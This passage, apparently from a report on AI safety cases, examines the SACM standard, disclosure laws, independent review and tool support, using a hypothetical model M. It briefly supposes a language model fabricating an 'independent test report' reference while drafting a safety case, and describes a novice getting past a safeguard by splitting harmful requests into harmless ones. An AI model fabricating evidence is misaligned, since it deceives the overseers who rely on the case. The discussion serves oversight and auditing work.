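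None of these texts requires SACM. California and New York require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and a developer could mention SACM in that explanation. Neither state specifies a format for the retained text or requires proof that it hasn't been changed. M's frozen case would satisfy the five-year rule, but so would ordinary documents that someone could have edited during that time.

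The two states' publication requirements might not cover safety cases. Large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but they can leave almost everything out of a summary without redacting anything. The main legal limit on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Publishing the 98.8% figure without the 95.7% figure might violate this ban.

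In M's case, though, the ban may not apply. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its clause on cyberattacks covers models that act without meaningful human oversight. A novice who directs M step by step is arguably overseeing it. The attack would also have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

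Regulators in both states also start with summaries, which large developers send them every three months or on another schedule. These summaries cover the risks from the developers' internal use of frontier models, and the public can't obtain them through records requests. To get M's whole case, a regulator would therefore need some other power to demand it, or the developer's cooperation.

### What a reader has to believe

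Suppose a customer receives a redacted copy of the September case. C3 is masked, the drill log is missing, and a note reads "Withheld for security reasons. An independent reviewer has read the full case." To rely on C1, the customer has to accept four things about the withheld material.

| What the customer has to believe | What a reviewer's statement can add |
|---|---|
| The withheld material exists | A lot, if the reviewer opened it |
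| It supports what the developer claims | A lot about what is in the document, less about whether the document is true |
| Someone competent and independent read it | Little, because the reviewer is vouching for themselves |
| The developer removed nothing that counts against the claim | Something, but only for the material the reviewer could see |

Outside parties can most easily establish that a piece of evidence exists. The hash in a signed manifest shows that the developer had some file on the day of the decision, and a reviewer can confirm that it was a drill log. "We read a log of two bypasses" is a better statement than "we read the evidence" because readers can see how little evidence there was to review.

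The reviewer can also confirm that the log records repairs in 40 and 61 hours, but can't tell from the log alone whether engineers really took that long. METR had the same difficulty with Anthropic's compute estimates. Interviews can help. METR asked to interview staff who hadn't seen the company's written answers, so that they couldn't simply repeat them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. M's reviewer could go further by trying a new bypass and timing the repair.

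To judge a reviewer's competence and independence, a customer needs evidence from outside the review, including who paid the reviewer, who could block publication and what else the reviewer has published. Competence also varies by subject. METR did not deeply investigate Anthropic's claim that automated AI research would be an early sign of danger in other fields, because METR lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. A review is more useful when it lists what the reviewer didn't assess.

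Missing adverse evidence is the hardest problem. M's reviewer could compare the full September case with the customer's copy and accurately report that the developer had removed no objection from the copy. But E3, the tester's report with the count of 957, isn't in the September case. The developer replaced it after the same tester counted 984 for candidate 3.

The regulator, who has both cases, can see that the tester's count rose by 27 although S was the same. The increase may have an innocent explanation, such as candidate 3 giving less useful answers when S only partly blocked a request, or the developer may have given the tester new grading instructions. The September reviewer had no reason to ask about the increase. Reviewers should therefore request rejected cases, incident records and a list of every test the developer ran, and state which of these they received.

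In its "assurance checklist", METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. METR also asked the company to let employees see its answers. METR still has to rely on the company's word, but a false answer is riskier when hundreds of colleagues can read it.

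### How much a favourable review should count

A rough calculation shows why the reviewer's access matters so much. Suppose 10% of developers in M's position are hiding serious adverse evidence. Suppose also that 90% of those redact the section in question, and that 30% of honest developers redact it for good reasons. Among the developers who redact it, the share with something to hide is:

```
(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25
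```

The redaction alone raises the customer's suspicion from 10% to 25%. Suppose a reviewer clears every honest developer and catches 80% of the others. After a favourable review, the chance that the developer is hiding something falls to about 6%. If the reviewer sees only selected files and catches 20%, the chance falls only slightly, from 25% to about 21%. These percentages are invented, but the customer can ask of any real review whether the reviewer would have found a problem if there had been one.

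If a developer can block publication but hires only one reviewer, a customer who sees a favourable review can still conclude that the reviewer found no problem. But the developer could also hire three reviewers and publish only the most favourable review. If each independently misses a problem 20% of the time, at least one of the three will miss it 49% of the time, and the probability that a problem exists despite the favourable review rises from 6% to 14%. Announcing the reviewer in advance prevents this, because people will notice if the review never appears. Anthropic let METR speak publicly about its 2026 reviews while they were still under way.

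### Fuller disclosure or restricted access

People who want developers to publish more can cite C4. The head of safety signed off on the assumption that R represented what novices would ask, and a reviewer might have accepted it too. If several thousand security workers had read the case, one of them would probably have asked about attacks that a user splits into harmless requests. Public readers also don't depend on the developer for access, so they have less reason to soften their criticism.

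Secrecy about safeguards may not last long either. Attackers can experiment with M repeatedly, and the novice found the gap without reading anything. Security engineers generally prefer systems that stay secure when an attacker knows how they work. If S works only while its design is secret, the case should include that secrecy as an assumption.

People who favour restricted access can also point to C4. If it had been published, every attacker would have known to try requests unlike those in R, and the developer couldn't have taken the information back. The developer might have needed months to build a better version of S, while an attacker would have needed an afternoon to try such requests.

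They can also argue that a few readers with full access learn more than many readers with a partial copy. METR found the problem with chain-of-thought training by asking follow-up questions, which members of the public can't do. And if authors expect a newspaper to print their doubts, they may write fewer of them down, which would make the frozen case less useful to everyone, including the head of safety.

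Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers can be trusted to object and whether anyone has to listen to them. If a well-staffed regulator read M's full case and could stop the release, the public would lose less by seeing only a short version. The argument for publishing the full case is much stronger when the developer chose the only outside reader and can silence them.

The two sides could agree more easily on a time limit. C3's 72 hours and the filter settings are sensitive while S is in use, but much less sensitive once the developer has replaced S. The developer could give every redaction a date for reconsideration and publish whatever has become harmless by then. California would allow the developer to delete the unredacted text after five years. For M, publishing most of it would be better.

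## How well the standard works in use

A regulator can check a developer's safety case only if its software interprets the file the same way the developer's software does. OMG wrote SACM's conformance rules to make this likely, but two tools can follow the rules and still show different cases from the same file.

### What a conforming tool has to do

OMG lists five conformance points for version 2.3. For each one, software has to import and export a particular kind of XMI file.

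| Conformance point | What the tool must exchange | What it may ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance Case Model | Whole assurance case packages | Nothing in the metamodel |
| Argumentation Model | Argument packages | Evidence records and definitions |
| Artifact Model | Artifact packages | Arguments and definitions |
| Terminology Model | Terminology packages | OMG doesn't specify |
| SACM UML Profile | SACM models from UML tools | OMG doesn't specify |

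SACM's only mandatory conformance point is the Assurance Case Model. On a strict reading, a tool that handles only arguments therefore doesn't conform to SACM, but OMG also describes such a tool as conforming at the Argumentation Model point. A salesperson could honestly call the tool "SACM-compliant", so a buyer should ask which conformance points it meets.

If the regulator's tool supports only arguments, C1 might appear as an empty box, because its words are in the terminology package, and E1 would point to a missing record. The tool might not give a warning, since a reference to a missing record is valid.

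Even a fully conformant tool can lose content when it imports a file and exports it again, because OMG's wording doesn't require the exported file to contain everything in the original. A tool could drop K1, the claim about how far to trust E1, and still write a valid file.

The drafts for version 2.4 propose six more points, covering joins, advanced arguments, diagrams, assessments, dates and durations, and types of named value. All six are optional, so a tool maker could choose any of 64 combinations. If the developer's tool supports joins and the regulator's doesn't, the "and" between C2 and C3 may be lost in the transfer. The point for diagrams would fill a gap that OMG had earlier ruled outside the standard's scope. A draft chapter, *SACM View*, defines how to store diagrams in the same file as the model, but only tools that adopt this option would have to read them.

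### Moving a case between tools

Many authors will start from an existing GSN diagram. In 2019 SACM had no graphical notation, and Wei and colleagues advised engineers to draw the argument in GSN and let software convert it. Most of the conversion is simple. For example, a GSN goal becomes a claim, and an assumption becomes a claim marked as assumed.

Strategies are harder to convert. A strategy is a box between goals, whereas ArgumentReasoning is a note on a link, so the converter has to find the goals above and below the strategy and create an inference between them. Arguments in CAE have to be converted the same way. The conversion rule printed in the 2019 paper creates both the ArgumentReasoning and the inference but has no line that attaches them, though the working code may do so. Wheeler found the same connection unclear in the standard.

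Converting from SACM back to GSN loses more. According to Wei and colleagues, GSN had no equivalent of a defeated claim and no specific way to express a counter-argument. If the regulator's tool stored M's August case as GSN of that period, the outside tester's report would have no proper place, and C2 would look undisputed.

SACM 2.3 doesn't contain the conversion rules for GSN and CAE. OMG's annex to the standard, *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, links to two outside websites for them. The CAE link leads to a page run by Adelard, which makes the assurance case tool ASCE. In 2019, Wei and colleagues complained that Adelard claimed support for SACM 2.0 while the page still used elements from an older version. Adelard may have updated the page since. Under a draft note for version 2.4, the annex would include the mappings.

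Tool makers have been slow to adopt SACM's own notation too. Wei and colleagues were building a SACM tool called ACME and expected it to be the first to use the notation once OMG approved it. OMG published the notation in 2020, but *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) still described ACME as a GSN editor with SACM underneath, and listed support for the SACM notation as future work. The paper names five other tools that automate work on assurance cases (AdvoCATE, ASCE, Astah GSN, CertWare and D-Case Editor), but doesn't report moving a case between any of them and ACME.

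M's developer could run that test in an afternoon by sending the regulator the 14-element example in the argument package, asking for an export from the regulator's tool, and comparing the two files. The comparison would need to cover the elements' properties as well as their number, because a file can return with all 14 elements but without the counter flag on L4 or the "assumed" status of C4.

### What the studies of users measured

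In 2014 there was hardly any use of SACM to study. For *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM*, de la Vara searched Google and Google Scholar and selected 28 publications that had analysed the standard, implemented it or discussed using it. Fifteen only mentioned a possible connection with their own work, and just one gave a realistic and fairly detailed example of SACM in use. Twenty-two were about safety, and people connected with a single European research project had contributed to 12 of those. De la Vara also worked on that project and did the review alone, so he may have missed some publications.

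That review covered version 1.0, which OMG has since largely rebuilt. In it, de la Vara argued that nobody had shown a need for most of SACM's classes, because nobody had published examples that used them. An AI developer could reasonably raise the same objection to the more obscure classes today.

In *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, Selviandro (2021) designed SACM's graphical notation and tested it. He compared participants' accuracy and speed when building assurance cases in the new notation and in GSN. He also compared the notation with an alternative design and surveyed experienced users, who found SACM's notation more intuitive than an existing one. This is encouraging, because the notation has to compete with one that engineers already know. However, Selviandro was testing his own design, and he proposed a further experiment with more experienced users and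 more complex examples.

The tests also measured whether people could draw and recognise the elements. Whoever approves M needs to find the flaw in an argument, which is a different skill. A more useful experiment for AI releases would give half the reviewers the September case as prose and the other half the same case as a SACM diagram, then count how many in each group ask about attacks that a user splits into harmless requests.

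### How much time a tool saves

ACCESS is a seven-step method for developing a system alongside its assurance case. Wei, Foster and colleagues tested it with three engineers of roughly equal expertise. One wrote everything as text, another used models without ACME, and the third used ACME. Each produced a case for the same two subsystems, a power supply for an underwater vehicle and a navigation unit for a search-and-rescue robot.

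The published totals for the power supply are 505, 262 and 87 minutes. They are not quite comparable, because the engineer who worked in text couldn't do the last two steps, which turn the case into one that software checks while the system runs. For the five steps that all three completed, the times were:

| Work on the power supply | Text | Models without ACME | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3: plan, write and refine the case | 125 min | 86 min | 79 min |
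| Steps 4 and 5: check the engineering documents and the whole case | 380 min | 99 min | 4 min |
| Total | 505 min | 185 min | 83 min |

ACME barely sped up writing safety cases compared with other modelling tools. Almost all of its advantage came from automatic checks. One of these checks that the design of the underwater vehicle's safety controller includes the transitions that should slow the vehicle near an obstacle. If an engineer deletes one of these transitions, ACME flags the evidence that relied on it.

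With one engineer per method, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the person. The navigation unit showed a similar pattern (1,143, 502 and 105 minutes), but the same three people did the work, so differences in their speed could explain both results. The four minutes also look too short. Step 4 can include modelling how the system behaves, which takes longer than one minute for a power supply, so the figure may cover little more than running the checks. The study didn't measure whether any of the six cases was correct.

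M's developer would save less time, because most of the work behind C2 is grading. Grading 1,000 responses at one minute each takes a person nearly 17 hours, whatever format the safety case is in.

The size of a safety case is unlikely to be a problem. ACME evaluated models with 5,689 elements in 4.1 seconds, struggled at 5.7 million elements and ran out of memory at 569 million. M's case has fewer than a hundred. A developer who made a separate SACM element for every response in a very large test could reach the range where ACME struggled, so it would be better to keep the responses in an ordinary data file and point to that.

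### Proofs inside the case

*Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool that links SACM claims to computer-checked proofs. If a design change invalidates a proof, the proof checker, Isabelle, reports the failure at once.

The team tried this on Tokeneer, a well-known test problem about a secure room whose door unlocks for people with the right card and fingerprint. They proved that the system meets three of its security requirements, including the rule that an alarm must sound if the door stays open too long. They also found that the original specification lacked some conditions the proofs needed.

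A fourth requirement was that the door may unlock only close to a person's permitted hours. The original engineers had expressed this mathematically in terms of an operation during which the system's clock can't move. A statement about time means very little under that condition, so the team couldn't give a worthwhile proof without changing the statement.

A person must therefore still judge whether the mathematics in a proof means the same as the English. In the published case, that judgement is a claim marked as assumed, much like C4. The problem is worse for M's developer, because nobody knows how to write "no material help with serious cyberattacks" as a formula. The developer could perhaps prove something narrower, such as that no response can reach a customer before the filter has scored it. This would be useful, but it wouldn't have stopped the three scripts, which the filter scored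 and allowed.

The Tokeneer example also shows the limits of a format check. The main claim is that the system meets a security requirement, and a claim about a proof supports it. In the code that Foster and colleagues print, the inference appears to run the wrong way, from the main claim to the supporting one, which is the direction of GSN's arrows. Isabelle reported no error because a link between two claims is well formed in either direction.

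If L1 were reversed in this way, M's release check would find nothing beneath C1 and would let M pass, even if C1 depended on defeated or unfinished claims.

The 2024 paper also contains errors. Its converter writes the link from a proof to a claim as an inference, although SACM has a separate link type for evidence. For the underwater vehicle, the text requires a check on transitions t4, t5 and t6, but the printed rule looks up t4, t6 and t7. These may be typing errors that never reached the working software. Still, several of the people who made them helped write the standard, so an AI developer's safety team, which would be using it for the first time, could make similar mistakes.

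Except for de la Vara's review, all of these studies come from teams at or closely connected with the University of York, which helped to write SACM. These teams had little reason to look for cases where a simpler format would have done better, though that doesn't make their results wrong. None of the systems studied was a publicly released AI model.

### Cases written by language models

A developer of language models will naturally want to use one to draft its safety cases. SACM seems well suited to this, since software can reject a badly formed draft and the model can try again until the file passes. But a model could invent an "independent test report", create an ArtifactReference for it and link it correctly to C2, and the file would still be valid. To catch this, the developer should require every reference to lead to a real file with a hash in the manifest, and a person should open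 that file.

Translating a prose case into SACM carries a similar risk. Suppose a model doing this gets 1% of the elements wrong. A case with 14 elements would have an 87% chance of containing no errors, if the errors were independent, but one with 1,000 elements would contain about ten. A misspelt name would hardly matter, but if an error changed C4 from assumed to asserted, the head of safety would never have had to sign for it.

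A model may be more useful as a reviewer, because a person can quickly dismiss a bad objection. The developer should measure how well the model reviews before relying on it. It could plant twenty known flaws in old cases, such as a reversed link or a test on the wrong candidate, and count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Even a model that found all twenty might miss the three scripts, since nothing in the file mentions them. A model from the same family as M might also share M's blind spots.

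### Objections to safety cases in general

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will probably find some. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. In her own method, STPA, engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and work back to what could cause them, including parts that do exactly what their designers intended.

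The example of M supports her side. The developer wrote a test set, built safeguards that passed it, and argued that M was safe. If someone had started from a successful attack and asked how M could have contributed while S worked perfectly, they might well have thought of the three scripts.

Defenders can reply that a safety case doesn't have to replace this kind of analysis, and that a written argument gives critics something definite to attack. SACM helps a little by giving objections a permanent place, but it can't make anyone look for them. A format could even strengthen the bias slightly if authors concentrate on filling in a template.

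Haddon-Cave complained that the Nimrod safety case had become paperwork. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for about thirty years. The contractor left a large proportion of the hazards open or unclassified and didn't tell its customer how large that proportion was.

A standard data format would have helped with that last failure. If every hazard is an element with a status, the customer can count the open ones without asking the contractor. The format wouldn't have helped with the assumption, because people who already believe that a system is safe can fill in a SACM file as carelessly as they fill in a form. A tool that shows a red mark beside each problem gives them another way to be careless, because an engineer under pressure may edit the file just to make the marks disappear.

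Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". SACM allows all of this, but its three kinds of package, its bindings and its long list of classes don't encourage brevity. M's developer should write the page that the head of safety will read first, and build the SACM file to support it.

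A more basic doubt is whether safety cases make systems safer at all. Industries that use them also have inspectors, training and strict engineering rules, so it is hard to tell which of these prevents accidents. The choice of format does not help settle this today, but if many developers used the same format, researchers could at least compare claims with later incidents and learn which kinds of claims tend to fail.

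### Is a simpler format enough?

A developer can get much of SACM's benefit from a plain text file with a few agreed fields:

```
C2:
  text: S blocks at least 98% of the harmful requests in R
  status: asserted
  evidence: [E1]
  counter-evidence: [E3]
C4:
  text: R represents what novices would ask
  status: assumed
  accepted-by: nobody yet
```

An engineer could learn this in ten minutes and write a short program to run M's release check on it. Ordinary version-control software would show who changed C4 and when.

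| Format | Cost to start | What software can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain document | Almost none | Search for words | Tracing the effect of a change by hand |
| GSN diagram | A drawing tool and some training | Little, unless the tool stores a model | Hard to read when large |
| Simple text format | A few days to agree on the fields | Trace links and find open claims | Nobody else's tools can read it |
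| SACM | Weeks of learning, and a suitable tool | The same, and exchange with other SACM tools | Complexity and uneven tool support |

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer's simple private format takes 20 hours to set up and saves 8 hours of tracing per release, while SACM takes 150 hours and saves 10. The simple format recovers its setup time by the third release and SACM by the fifteenth. Now suppose that each outside party needs 30 hours to write software that reads the private format. Five of them would need 150 hours in total, as much as the developer would need to set up SACM. At about that point, SACM takes less time overall, provided that the recipients already have tools that read it correctly.

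M's developer must satisfy a regulator, an auditor and an evaluator, and there is no sign that any of them owns a SACM tool. The developer would do better to start with the simple format and include SACM's distinctions in it, with separate entries for each link, its status and whether it counts against its target. A program could then convert the file if a regulator asked for SACM. If the developer leaves out those details now, someone will have to reconstruct them later from memory.
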